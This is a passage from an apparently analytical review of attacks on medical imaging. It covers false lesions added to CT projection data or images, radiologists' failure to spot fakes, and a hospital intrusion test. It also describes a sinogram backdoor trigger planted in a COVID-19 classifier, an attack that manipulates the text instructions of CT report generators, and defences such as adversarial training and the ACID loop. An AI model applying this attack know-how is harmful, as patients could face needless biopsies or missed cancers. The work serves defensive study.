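A false nodule must be well made to get this response. In a separate test, the researchers cut out real nodules and used a program to paste them into healthy scans. One of the radiologists, who knew that some scans were fake, identified all ten pasted nodules but also rejected three of ten genuine ones. The pasted nodules cut across airways and had the wrong noise around them. A lesion added to the projection data would have the right noise around it but could still cut across an airway.

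With permission from a working hospital, Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an intruder could reach the images there. At night, after cleaners had opened the doors, they connected a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, between the CT scanner's workstation and the network that carries images to the archive. They installed it and hid it under a floor panel in 30 seconds, and could then control it by Wi-Fi from the waiting room. The device intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The scan crossed the network in readable form, even on a connection that was supposed to be encrypted. The scanner had already computed the images by then, so the test does not show that an intruder could have reached the projection data.

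### Recognising a fake

In most other reader studies, radiologists judge whether an image is real instead of diagnosing the patient. Because the question makes them suspicious, they probably detect fake images better than a busy doctor with no reason for suspicion would.

In Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, five breast radiologists looked at 436 mammograms. Half were fakes in which a GAN had added or removed signs of cancer. The radiologists then studied 100 real images beside their altered versions, with a map of the differences, and tried again on 440 new images. The table gives the share of each kind that they identified correctly:

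| Reader | Years of experience | Fakes, before lesson | Fakes, after | Real images, before | Real images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only Reader 3 clearly benefited. Reader 2 caught more fakes but came to distrust half of the genuine mammograms, and Reader 5 caught fewer fakes than before. Zhou and colleagues think a few extra false alarms would be tolerable if they exposed an attack. That may be true of Reader 3's false alarms, but Reader 2 had too many for the argument to apply.

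#### Single lesions in real scans

The closest match to a phantom lesion is a single false lesion added to a real scan. Researchers make such images to train software or test scanners, not to deceive anyone. Kannan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to draw nodules in full chest CT scans in *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models*. *CAFusion* (2025) describes a similar method for lymph nodes near the rectum.

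Aghakhanolia, Fowler and colleagues (2026), in *LesionStudio*, worked on positron emission tomography (PET), which maps a radioactive tracer in the body. They added lesions to the raw data of lymphoma patients before reconstruction, as Ma and colleagues had done with lung nodules in CT. These are the results from all four:

| Study | What the researchers altered | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
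| Ma and colleagues | CT projection data | Two residents, two radiologists | AUC 0.57 for residents, 0.69 for radiologists |
| Aghakhanolia and colleagues | Raw PET data | One physician | AUC 0.49 |
| Kannan and colleagues | Finished CT images | One radiologist | 56 of 100 nodules correct |
| *CAFusion* | Finished images | Two radiologists | 58% and 61% correct |

None of these readers could reliably pick out the false lesions (guessing gives an AUC of 0.5). The PET physician judged 26 of the 30 inserted lesions suspicious but could not tell them from the patients' own disease. An attacker would want false lesions to be both noticed and mistaken for real disease. However, with one physician and 30 lesions, the margin of error for the AUC runs from 0.34 to 0.64, so the physician may have had a modest ability to tell false lesions from real ones.

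The radiologist in Kannan's study judged 66 nodules correctly when shown close-ups, but 56 when shown the whole lung. Kannan and colleagues take this as a sign that the nodules were in believable places, though with only 100 nodules, the drop could also be due to chance.

#### Whole images made by general-purpose AI

General-purpose image generators can now make convincing fakes. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested chest X-rays that OpenAI's and Google's image generators made from findings in real radiology reports. Four radiologists recognised as fake 56 per cent of the images made from text alone, and 34 per cent of those made when the models also received a real, normal X-ray. They wrongly called 7.6 per cent of the real images fake.

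At those rates, a radiologist's suspicion would be almost useless for detecting fakes in a hospital. If one image in 10,000 were a fake of the harder kind, radiologists would wrongly reject about 760 genuine images in every 10,000 and catch the fake a third of the time, which is more than 2,000 false alarms for each fake caught. In practice, they would probably raise fewer alarms and miss more fakes, because fakes would be much rarer than in the study, where four-fifths of the images were synthetic.

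In a study described in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), Mickael Tordjman's team also asked 17 radiologists from six countries for diagnoses, at first without telling them that ChatGPT had made half of the X-rays. Seven of the 17 noticed that the set contained AI images, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, though RSNA's release can be read as meaning that they recognised 41 per cent of the fakes. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that their diagnoses were about 92 per cent accurate on fake and real images alike, so they generally diagnosed the false disease specified in the prompt. After a warning, they told real from fake 75 per cent of the time.

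AI-made images may be easier to recognise among X-rays than among CT images. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, radiologists recognised 91 per cent of AI-made X-rays but only 70 per cent of AI-made CT images. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, four readers did no better than chance when judging wholly synthetic bone scans. Experience did not help in Tordjman's study or the one AuntMinnie describes, so a senior colleague's second opinion offers little protection.

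### Software that reads the scan

Hospitals increasingly use software as a first or second reader, but the same false lesion can mislead both the doctor and the software. The software tested in the CT-GAN study, which had won a million-dollar competition for detecting lung cancer, found cancer in all 30 patients with added nodules. In the mammography study, altering the images reversed the software's answer in 251 of the 363 cases it had got right. Adding signs of cancer changed the answer in 209 of 319 healthy cases (66 per cent), and removing them changed it in 42 of 44 cancer cases (95 per cent). Before the images were altered, this software had recognised only 44 of the 74 real cancers.

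The newest target is software that writes the radiology report. *No Evidence of Disease* (Irshad, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes an attack that altered both the scan and the accompanying text instructions given to two chest CT report generators. The attack made the programs omit high-risk findings such as nodules, or invent them. A radiologist who looked at the scan could notice that a reported nodule wasn't there, whereas a false lesion created by changing the projection data would appear in both the scan and the report.

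Software that doesn't diagnose anyone can also affect patients. The network in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* predicts how confidently a person would see a faint insert in a test object, and physicists can use such predictions to choose the radiation dose. A quick attack on the finished images changed the predicted score in up to 75 per cent of cases, and a slower one that searches for the smallest effective change succeeded in about half. A shift of one step on the four-point scale can count as a success, so these rates probably overstate the practical damage. Training on attacked images cut the slower attack's success rate for the score to 7 per cent. If a hospital relied on wrong predictions, it might choose a dose too low to show real lesions or higher than patients need.

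### From a false nodule to an operation

No study has followed patients whose scans were deliberately altered to show false lesions, because such a study would be unethical. The best substitute is data from lung cancer screening, which finds many suspicious nodules that turn out to be harmless. The figures below therefore describe ordinary false positives, most of which are real structures such as scars or small lymph nodes.

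How doctors follow up on a lung nodule depends largely on its size. The Fleischner Society's 2017 guidelines, which many radiologists use for nodules found by chance, generally recommend no follow-up for a solid nodule under 6 mm in a low-risk patient. For one over 8 mm, they suggest considering another CT scan after three months, a PET scan or a biopsy. The nodules added in CT-GAN averaged 14.4 mm.

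The US National Lung Screening Trial gave about 26,700 current and former heavy smokers up to three yearly CT scans. Its main report, from 2011, counted 24 per cent of the scans as positive, and only 3.6 per cent of the positive ones led to a diagnosis of lung cancer. (Kannan and colleagues cite the same percentage to explain why examples of malignant nodules are scarce.) The positive scans led to these further steps:

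| Next step | Share of positive scans |
|---|---|
| Another chest CT scan | 50% |
| PET scan | 8% |
| Needle biopsy through the chest wall | 2% |
| Bronchoscopy (a camera passed into the airways) | 4% |
| Surgery | 4% |

These shares include the patients who did have cancer, and those patients account for much of the surgery. Among positive scans that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, about one in 1,700 led to a major complication from an invasive procedure, so an ordinary false positive is usually a nuisance and rarely causes serious harm.

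A deliberately added nodule would probably do more harm than the trial's false alarms. The trial counted any nodule of 4 mm or more as positive, so most of its false alarms were small, while an attacker can make a nodule large enough that doctors would act on it. The radiologists in the CT-GAN study wanted immediate biopsy or surgery for a third of the false nodules, several times the share of positive scans in the trial that led to either.

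Wiener and colleagues (2011) examined hospital records for 15,865 needle biopsies of lung nodules in four US states. The lung partly collapsed in 15 per cent of cases, 6.6 per cent of all patients needed a chest tube to drain the air, and 1 per cent had a haemorrhage. At these rates, if a third of patients with a false nodule had a needle biopsy, about one in 20 of everyone with a false nodule would suffer a collapsed lung from a biopsy they did not need.

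Complications also seem to be more common in everyday practice than in the trial. Huo and colleagues (2019) found them after about 22 to 24 per cent of invasive procedures for lung abnormalities in US insurance records, more than double the trial's rate. On average, a minor complication added about $6,300 in costs and a major one $56,800.

The evidence on anxiety is more reassuring. Gareen and colleagues (2014) surveyed participants in the screening trial one and six months after their scans, and those with false positives were no more anxious on average than those with clear scans. But these participants had volunteered for screening, and someone who is scanned after a car accident and told of four new lung nodules may be much more distressed. Mirsky and colleagues point out that fear alone could serve an attacker, such as one who wants a political candidate to withdraw.

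### What could expose the error

An earlier scan could speed up the biopsy of a false nodule instead of preventing it. Zhou and colleagues note that old images and medical records can reveal a wholly fabricated image, because the anatomy belongs to someone else. But an altered scan still shows the right patient's anatomy, so comparing it with old images would show only that the nodule is new. In the 2022 version of Lung-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for screening scans, a new solid nodule of 8 mm or more ranks among the most suspicious findings.

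Checking neighbouring slices helps radiologists spot a false lesion only if the attacker was careless, because CT-GAN and the methods that add lesions to projection data work in three dimensions. A second radiologist who reads the same images will also see the false nodule.

A new scan is a much stronger check because it produces new projection data with new noise. A false lesion caused by a chance noise pattern or a single attack should disappear. The patient does receive another dose of radiation, about 1.5 millisieverts for the low-dose scans in the screening trial, which is roughly half of what people receive from natural sources in a year. For a patient with a suspicious nodule, this is a much smaller risk than a needle biopsy.

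If a repeat scan on the same day shows no nodule, doctors can tell that something was wrong with the first scan. If the nodule is gone from a repeat scan three months later, a radiologist would reasonably conclude that an infection had cleared up. The patient would avoid surgery, but nobody would discover the attack.

A repeat scan also fails if the attacker still has access. Mirsky and colleagues found they could make a nodule appear to grow between scans by training the network to produce nodules of a chosen diameter. Growth is one of the strongest signs of cancer, so if the attack persisted, the repeat scan, which is otherwise the best safeguard, would give doctors a reason to operate. Scanning the patient on a different machine, preferably at another hospital, would reduce this risk.

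PET offers partly independent evidence, because a lesion that doesn't exist takes up no tracer. A 14 mm nodule with no tracer uptake is less likely to be cancer, but some slow-growing cancers also take up little of it, so doctors might still want a biopsy.

CT-guided needle biopsy includes a safeguard because the doctor takes new images to plan the needle's path, and a false nodule should not appear in them. If the attacker alters those images too and the biopsy goes ahead, the sample will contain only normal lung. Doctors often attribute such a result to the needle missing its target, so they may repeat the biopsy or recommend surgery. Surgery would show that there was no nodule, but the patient would have lost healthy lung.

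### When the attack hides disease

Most of these safeguards are missing when an attack removes a real lesion, because doctors have no reason to order another scan if the first looks normal. The disease may go undetected until the next screening or until it causes symptoms, and a lung cancer may have spread by then.

Warnings also seem to help less when a lesion has been removed. In CT-GAN, the warning made much less difference for removed nodules than for added ones. A radiologist can examine a false nodule directly, but has to search the whole lung for slightly unusual tissue to find a removed one. The mammography readers also found removals somewhat harder. Before their lesson, four of the five recognised a smaller share of the images with cancer removed than of those with cancer added.

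## Who could alter projection data in a hospital

In the CT-GAN hospital test, intruders hid a device that intercepted images the scanner had already computed. To alter projection data, an attacker needs deeper access to the scanner's own computers or their software.

### Where the data are and how long they last

Mahler, Elovici and Shahar (2020), in *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices*, traced the path of the data through a typical CT scanner. The gantry, the ring that holds the X-ray tube and detectors, sends its readings (the projection data) to a computer called the image reconstruction system. In some models, the readings pass through the control PC where the technician works. The reconstruction system turns them into images in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and the control PC sends these images across the hospital network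 to the archive. The projection data usually stay inside the scanner.

Hospitals also tend not to keep projection data for long. According to Ridley's *Storing raw CT data may cut unnecessary repeat studies*, they have not typically kept raw CT data once they have stored the images. Radiologists at Yale wanted to change this because they estimated that reprocessing old data could replace up to 1.9 per cent of scans. *Greening computed tomography*, a 2026 position paper by Italian radiologists, would let hospitals delete raw data after a set period once a doctor has validated the report, although its "raw data" may mean thin image slices rather than projections. Neither source gives a typical number of days that hospitals keep the data.

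Changing the stored projections after the scanner has sent its images to the archive has no effect unless a technician runs the reconstruction again. An attacker therefore has to act in the short time between the scan and the first reconstruction, or wait for a case that someone reprocesses.

Proprietary formats also make projection data harder to alter. Raw CT data have no formally adopted standard, according to *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023). In NIBIB's *Mayo Clinic researchers contribute unique CT data to public repository* (2020), the medical physicist Cynthia McCollough explains that manufacturers generally give decoding tools only to a few research partners.

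| | Projection data | Finished images |
|---|---|---|
| Usual location | Inside the scanner | Scanner, network, archive, reading workstations |
| Format | The manufacturer's own | DICOM, a public standard |
| Usually kept for | A short time | Years |
| Who looks at them | Almost nobody | Radiologists and other doctors |

Radiotherapy is a partial exception. Many treatment machines have a built-in cone-beam CT scanner, which doctors use to check the patient's position before irradiating a tumour. Hospitals exported raw projections and the scan geometry from Elekta and Varian machines for *COBRA2026* (2026), a public collection of pelvic scans, so their staff can evidently extract such data. But exporting a copy is much easier than replacing the original with an altered version before the machine uses it.

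### What an attacker would need

The most direct way to alter projection data is to control the reconstruction computer. According to Mahler and colleagues, this is usually a standard Windows PC that is hard to keep updated because it runs the manufacturer's special software. In an earlier survey, *Know Your Enemy*, Mahler, Nissim and colleagues (2018) judged the control PC to be the most vulnerable part of a CT system because of its central position. Manufacturers also often monitor scanners over the internet, so a service engineer, or someone who has stolen an engineer's login, might not have to enter the hospital.

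To add the projection of a lesion, an attacker must know the scanner's geometry, data format and corrections, but not the reconstruction algorithm. To exploit an instability in the algorithm, the attacker must either know the algorithm or use a change designed for another one that also works on it. Gandikota and colleagues found that changes can transfer between algorithms in this way, but they tested only attacks on the whole image. Nobody appears to have tested whether a false lesion designed for one algorithm also appears in the output of another.

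Secrecy about formats offers less protection than it once did. With the manufacturers' help, the Mayo Clinic converted patients' projections from one Siemens and one GE scanner model into an open format, and The Cancer Imaging Archive now offers them to researchers. Before the full release, the clinic had shared ten cases with nearly 500 research teams in 44 countries. An outsider can learn a good deal about the geometry of the two scanners from these files, but not how to write altered data back into the manufacturer's format.

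The same library is evidence that commercial software will process altered projections. To imitate low-dose scans, the Mayo team added noise to the Siemens data and reconstructed it with Siemens' own offline tools. The resulting images were shifted by a fraction of a pixel from those made on the scanner. The offline tools caused this shift, not the added noise. This suggests that an attacker who reconstructs data away from the scanner could leave small traces.

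The simpler attack is also faster, because calculating a lesion's projections takes only one pass through the forward operator. The localized search by Gandikota and colleagues took up to 250 rounds for one slice, or up to 2,500 for a nodule that crosses ten slices. At a tenth of a second per round, that would take about four minutes, and a spiral scan would need far more calculation per round than a single flat slice. If the patient is an emergency case, a doctor may be waiting for the images by then. Any attack on fresh data would have to run automatically and first find a place in the patient's anatomy where a nodule looks natural.

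### Why not simply alter the image?

An attacker who controls the reconstruction computer can also alter the images it produces. Editing those images requires no knowledge of the scanner's geometry or raw format, and the CT-GAN program already does it automatically. There are also more places to edit images than to edit projection data. Mirsky and colleagues marked six points in a hospital's imaging network where an attacker could alter finished scans, including the archive server, the radiology information system and the network wiring. At several of these points, the attacker could reach every scan in the hospital.

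Altering the projections has some advantages for an attacker over editing the finished images. As the lesion-insertion studies showed, the false lesion changes with the scanner's reconstruction settings as a real one would. Comparing the images with the stored raw data would expose an edited image, but not this lesion. Protections added after the scanner computes the images, such as digital signatures, would not detect it either, because the images already contain it. For now, few attackers would need these advantages, since the radiologists in the CT-GAN study nearly always believed the edited images. Projection data would become a more attractive target if hospitals protected finished images well.

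Security specialists have rated some of these threats. For their 2020 study, Mahler and colleagues listed 23 possible attacks on imaging devices. Four heads of hospital radiology departments rated how severe each would be, and four senior healthcare security experts rated the likelihood of nine general types of attack, from which the researchers calculated a likelihood for each item on the list. Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood:

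| Attack | Severity (0 to 5) | Likelihood (0 to 1) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 4.75 | 0.77 | 3.66 |
| Altering the results of an examination | 4.5 | 0.62 | 2.79 |
| Radiation overdose from a CT scanner | 4.5 | 0.55 | 2.49 |
| Altering images on the reconstruction computer | 3.5 | 0.62 | 2.17 |
| Manipulating a CT scanner's calibration | 3.5 | 0.52 | 1.82 |

The likelihoods are expert scores, not estimates of how often such attacks happen. The two attacks that alter images have the same likelihood score, probably because the researchers assigned both to the same general types. The equal scores therefore do not show that the reconstruction computer is as easy to reach as the archive. The radiologists also rated a false tumour a full point less severe when it was added on the reconstruction computer, which is puzzling because the harm to the patient would be the same.

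None of the 23 attacks changes the projection data of a particular scan. Manipulating the calibration comes closest, because the scanner uses calibration values to convert its readings into line integrals. But a calibration error in one detector cell shifts that cell's value by the same amount in every view, which produces a ring in the image around the centre of rotation. Creating a false lesion at a chosen place requires changes that vary with the viewing angle.

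### A trigger hidden in the measurements

The backdoor experiment by Yang and colleagues, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2024, is one of the few that assume an attacker with access to the scanner. As described earlier, adding a pattern to the sinogram made a COVID-19 classifier give the attacker's chosen answer for 98 per cent of scans, while the images looked unchanged. The paper specifies what access the attacker needs, although the attack doesn't create a false lesion.

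The researchers built the attack on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. They first trained the classifier normally until training was nearly finished. They then calculated which parts of the data mattered most to the classifier and which mattered to the reconstruction, and combined the results from all training scans into one pattern, the trigger. Finally, they trained the classifier on data containing the trigger.

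Taking the reconstruction into account was essential for hiding the attack. A trigger based only on the classifier worked on every scan, but the match between altered and original images was 5 decibels, compared with 42 for the full method, and the altered images were useless for diagnosis. An older method that hides its trigger in an image's frequencies did almost as well as the full method, with 99.6 per cent success at 38 decibels. The attack almost always failed with the trigger at a tenth of its full strength, but worked on 98 per cent of scans at three-tenths.

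These rates may be lower for new patients. The scans came from 160 people, and the researchers split them at random by image rather than by patient, so neighbouring slices from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. They also tested the attack on a public dataset, not on a working scanner.

The assumptions about access are harder to accept. Yang and colleagues put the trigger in the measured data because, they argue, hackers who break into a scanner can reach nothing else. But in the scanners that Mahler and colleagues describe, the finished images pass through the same computers, so a hacker could add a trigger to those images. The attacker also has to tamper with the classifier's training months or years earlier, and Yang and colleagues don't report what share of the training scans must contain the trigger. An outsider who breaks into one scanner would not have both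 kinds of access, but a supplier of diagnostic software might, as might someone who had long been altering scans at a hospital whose archive later became training data.

### Is anyone likely to try?

Reconstruction researchers tend to doubt that anyone would alter projection data in a hospital. Genzel and colleagues wrote that medical imaging typically has no adversary, and they used attacks mainly to measure how badly a method can fail. In *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) do not consider attacks a major concern in practice, because scanners are closed systems protected by passwords.

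Security researchers answer that scanners are less closed than this suggests. A password doesn't stop a technician or service engineer who has one, or malware that arrives in a software update. The reconstruction software isn't always the scanner manufacturer's own, since some hospitals add a clean-up network from another company. Mahler and colleagues report in their 2018 paper that they carried out several attacks on CT devices themselves, including altering image results, but they give no measurements and don't say which scanner they attacked or how they got in. Their summary also mentions disrupting the signals from which the scanner computes its images, which would be an attack on projection data, but the paper doesn't describe one. This paper, the 2020 risk ratings and CT-GAN all came from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, so much of the published case for the threat comes from one group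 of colleagues.

Recorded incidents show that attackers can get into hospital scanners, but in the following cases they wanted money or patient records. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 devices in over 150 countries, including imaging machines in British hospitals. The US Veterans Health Administration reported three infected medical devices in January 2016 alone. Imaging Technology News describes three hospitals where malware entered through an X-ray system, an MRI scanner and a fluoroscopy system. The article credits security software with stopping all three attacks, and may rely on the software vendor's account.

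Separating machines from the rest of a hospital's network can help protect them from an attack. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes malware that spread through a hospital's network in March 2021, compromised about ten computers in the radiotherapy department and took over its treatment-planning server. The treatment machines were not compromised, because they were behind the manufacturer's firewall, switched off or outside the hospital's main computer domain.

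No recorded incident appears to involve altered projection data. As of 2020, Mahler and colleagues knew of no cyberattack on a medical device that had physically injured a patient. A lack of reports would be strong evidence against ransomware attacks, because ransomware locks the machine and demands payment, but it is weaker evidence against false lesions, which could go unnoticed. Still, an attacker with this access has easier ways to make money, and anyone who wants to harm a particular patient could edit the finished images instead. The danger from deliberate changes to projection data is real but probably small at present, and it comes mainly from insiders and suppliers.

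### What regulators require

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new device applications since March 2023. It covers devices with software that can connect to the internet, including modern CT scanners. Manufacturers must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates, and list each device's software components.

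FDA guidance is not binding. According to *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices*, it advises manufacturers to assume that the hospital network may be hostile and that an attacker may alter, drop or replay the data on it. This assumption fits finished images better than projections, which usually don't cross that network. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists two other relevant threats, corrupted training data and inputs crafted to make a model give a wrong answer.

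The European Union has a more specific rule that does not yet apply to medical devices. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but amendments postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Freshfields.

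The amendments could also narrow what the rules cover. The EU Council's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS), describes a mechanism for limiting the AI Act where medical device law already has similar requirements for AI. The European Parliament's summary reports a narrower definition of "safety component". This could matter for a reconstruction network built into a scanner, which may count as high-risk only if it is a safety component. A clean-up program sold separately is itself a medical device. Until 2028, European manufacturers have to follow the existing Medical Device Regulation, which requires protection against unauthorised access but has no specific rule on adversarial inputs.

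Neither section 524B nor Article 15 requires manufacturers to reconstruct images from altered projections and check them for false lesions. FDA reviewers could ask for such a test in individual cases, but their exchanges with manufacturers are mostly confidential. Article 15 comes closest to requiring one, since projection data are the input to many reconstruction networks. But a manufacturer could use the words "where appropriate" to argue that the scanner is closed and the test is unnecessary. The AI Act also doesn't cover conventional algorithms such as FBP, although an attacker can add a false lesion to their input data too.

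## Tests of defences and warning checks

A more stable reconstruction algorithm can prevent attacks that exploit instability, but it will still show a lesion if an attacker has added the lesion's full projection to the data. Most published defences change the algorithm or inspect its output, so at best they help against instability. To guard against added projections, a hospital has to protect the measurements or scan the patient again.

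### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training makes a network's average error small. Adversarial training also feeds the network altered data and penalises it for getting the image wrong. In its basic form, the developer looks for the network N that makes

‖N(f) − u‖² + w · max ‖N(f + δ) − u‖²

as small as possible, on average over the training images. The maximum is over all changes δ within a budget ε, and the weight w sets how much accuracy on clean data the developer will give up for robustness.

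Raj, Bresler and Li applied this idea to image reconstruction in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020). They argued that attacks used in training should alter the measurements, not the image, and they trained a second network to produce the harmful changes. For linear methods, they proved that such training damps the components with small singular values, which amplify errors the most. In their experiments, they reconstructed small pictures from random measurements, not from CT data.

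The budget must be chosen carefully, because no network can resist every change of a given size and still show lesions that alter the data by a similar amount. The 1 per cent budget from the attacks on chest slices allows a change of about 0.08 on each ray. Suppose a network returned the healthy image for all data within 0.08 of a healthy scan, and the image with a lesion for all data within 0.08 of the same scan with that lesion. These two sets of data can't overlap, so the lesion has to add more than 0.16 to at least one ray. A disc 10 mm wide does that only if it is more than 800 HU denser than its surroundings. Full protection at this budget would therefore make the network miss nearly every soft-tissue lesion of that size. In practice, training would probably produce a compromise in which lesions look fainter, like the image (5.5, 4.5) in the two-pixel example.

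#### A robust method tested on real CT measurements

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, from June 2026, considers changes to the whole collection of scans instead of one scan at a time. The training looks for

min over N, max over P, of the average of ‖N(f) − u‖²

where P is any distribution of images and measurements close to the training data. In the version for reconstruction, the images stay the same and only their measurements move. The budget limits the average movement, so the worst case may involve large changes to a few scans and none to the rest.

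The researchers prove an upper bound on this worst-case error. It contains a penalty of L√ε, where L is the largest factor by which N multiplies a change in the data, so the training favours stable networks. If the images could also change, the penalty would be √(1 + L²)·√ε, which is nearly the same when L is large. By this bound, allowing changes only in the measurements makes little difference in a problem as ill-conditioned as CT.

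In practice, the method adds random noise to each measurement several times instead of searching for the worst change. It then combines the resulting errors with a formula that gives the largest ones more weight. For example, errors of 1 and 3 might count as 2.4 instead of their average, 2. Apart from this weighting, the method is close to jittering.

The CT test used laboratory scans of objects such as nuts, dried fruit and stones, with 3,600 views of 956 readings each. The researchers added simulated photon noise to these real measurements and compared two U-Nets on 750 test slices. They trained one with the new robust method and the other in the ordinary way, on noise equivalent to 1,000 photons per reading. The two performed about equally well at 1,000 photons, so the robust training did not obviously reduce accuracy. As the photon count fell to 30, the ordinary network's images lost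 structure and filled with noise, while the robust network's error grew much more slowly.

The comparison probably favours the new method, because the ordinary network was trained with only one noise level. Genzel and colleagues had made their networks robust by training them with noise of varying strength, and a network trained that way would have been harder to outperform.

The stability results were less favourable. The researchers added small random changes to the data and divided the average change in the image by the change in the data. By this measure, the ordinary network was more stable. But low sensitivity can be a fault, and the researchers suggest that this network produced a similar blurred image whatever the input, which is plausible.

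Neither result shows how the robust network would respond to an attack. With 3.4 million readings, random noise puts only about 1/1,900 of its size along any one harmful pattern, and the same is true of the noise used in training. Attacking the trained network directly would show how it responds, but the researchers did not do this on the CT data.

The method showed a measurable trade-off in a simpler experiment on blurred handwritten digits. The network was more accurate at low noise with a very small budget and more accurate at high noise with a very large one, but the large budget also smoothed the digits more. A hospital would have to choose between these, and smoothing is a poor choice where small, faint lesions matter.

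#### Theory for unrolled networks

A network trained to be robust on its training images may be less robust on images from new patients. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, studied this gap for an unrolled network called ADMM-DAD. The network learns a transform that turns an image into a list of more numbers than the image has pixels, only a few of which should be large.

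Kouni calls the difference between the error under attack on training images and on new images the adversarial generalisation error. With K layers, a transform with M rows and s training images, it grows no faster than roughly

√(K · M · log(1 + ε) / s)

Doubling the number of layers raises the bound by about 40 per cent, while earlier bounds for general networks are multiplied by a further factor for every layer. The slow growth with ε is also reassuring. But the theorem limits only the gap between performance on old and new patients, so a network that does equally badly on both could still satisfy it.

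The experiments used small greyscale photographs and random measurements that numbered a quarter of the pixels. For each attack size, Kouni trained and tested the networks with a single-step attack. These are the mean squared errors for ADMM-DAD and a rival, ISTA-net, both with ten layers:

| Attack size (L2) | ADMM-DAD, clean | ADMM-DAD, attacked | ISTA-net, clean | ISTA-net, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
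| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.229 | 0.229 |

Training ADMM-DAD against the largest attack instead of the smallest raised its error on clean data by more than a third. With the same change, ISTA-net practically stopped working. The loss of accuracy that comes with robustness therefore depends on the choice of network at least as much as on the training.

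The theory does not explain that choice well. A longer transform makes the bound worse, but in the experiments it lowered the error both with and without an attack. The results also do not transfer easily to CT, because random measurements rarely produce nearly equal data from very different images. Repeating the experiment on learned primal-dual, the most fragile network in the chest-slice attacks, would be more informative.

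### Algorithms that return to the data

Other researchers have tried to stabilise a network without retraining it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, built a loop called ACID around existing networks, in response to the instabilities that Antun and colleagues had found. It works like this:

1. The network reconstructs an image from the measured data.
2. A sparsity step, similar in purpose to TV, removes small differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels.
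3. The forward operator calculates the projections of the current image.
4. The loop subtracts these from the measured data. The remainder, called the residual, is what the image fails to explain.
5. The network reconstructs an image from the residual, the loop adds it to the current image, and the process returns to step 2.

In symbols, with S for the sparsity step, each round calculates

r = λ(f − Au) / (1 + λ)
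new u = S(u + N(r)/λ)

If the network inverted the data perfectly, each round would close 1/(1 + λ) of the distance to the true image before the sparsity step. A larger λ makes the loop follow the data more slowly. For CT, Wu and colleagues ran 100 rounds, although the PSNR settled after about 30, so a reconstruction needs many passes through the network instead of one.

#### When the loop converges

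The analysis of ACID assumes that the network's error is always smaller than the image it is reconstructing:

‖N(Au) − u‖ / ‖u‖ < 1

With a ratio of 0.5, each round at least halves the part of the error that the scanner can detect, so ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth or less. Wu and colleagues base the assumption on experiments and do not prove it for any particular network. The assumption is demanding because after the first round the network has to reconstruct residuals, which look nothing like its training images.

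The assumption also allows false lesions. In the two-pixel example, if both rays cross the pixels equally, (5, 5) and (6, 4) give identical readings. If the patient is (5, 5) and the network returns (6, 4), the error is only 20 per cent of the true image's norm, so the condition holds. But the residual is zero, so the loop makes no correction. Only the sparsity step can still shrink the false difference, and it would shrink a real one just as much. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the loop cannot correct errors in the null space, and they rely on good training to keep those errors small.

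#### Attacks on ACID

For CT, the loop contained Ell-50, the ellipse-trained network that had failed to reproduce inserted text. Wu and colleagues first attacked Ell-50 alone, then gave the same altered data to ACID. Ell-50 distorted edges and lost the text, while ACID reproduced both faithfully. The test gave ACID an advantage because the attack exploited weaknesses in Ell-50 rather than in the full loop.

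They then attacked the whole loop, using changes with a larger L2 norm than they had used against single networks. The text and other details remained clear, and PSNR and SSIM fell only slightly. This is much better evidence, but few proposed defences for CT reconstruction include such a test.

The evidence is still thin. All seven CT cases come from two original images. The attack changed the image before projection, as in the work of Antun and colleagues, so the size of the change in the sinogram is hard to judge. Searching for an attack through 100 rounds of the loop, each with a thresholding step, is also difficult, and a weak search could make the loop look safer than it is.

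Wu and colleagues tuned λ separately for different cases, using values from 0.76 to 60. A perfect network would close 57 per cent of the distance in each round at the lowest value and less than 2 per cent at the highest. They chose the settings partly from quality scores, which require the true image. A hospital has no true image and doesn't know which scans are under attack, so it would need one setting that works for all scans.

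#### Convergence without proof of stability

*LAMA-Net* builds a similar return to the data into the network's design. It reconstructs two things at once, the image x and a complete sinogram z, from a measured sinogram s that lacks many views. It does so by reducing the sum

½‖Ax − z‖² + (λ/2)‖P·z − s‖² + R(x) + Q(z)

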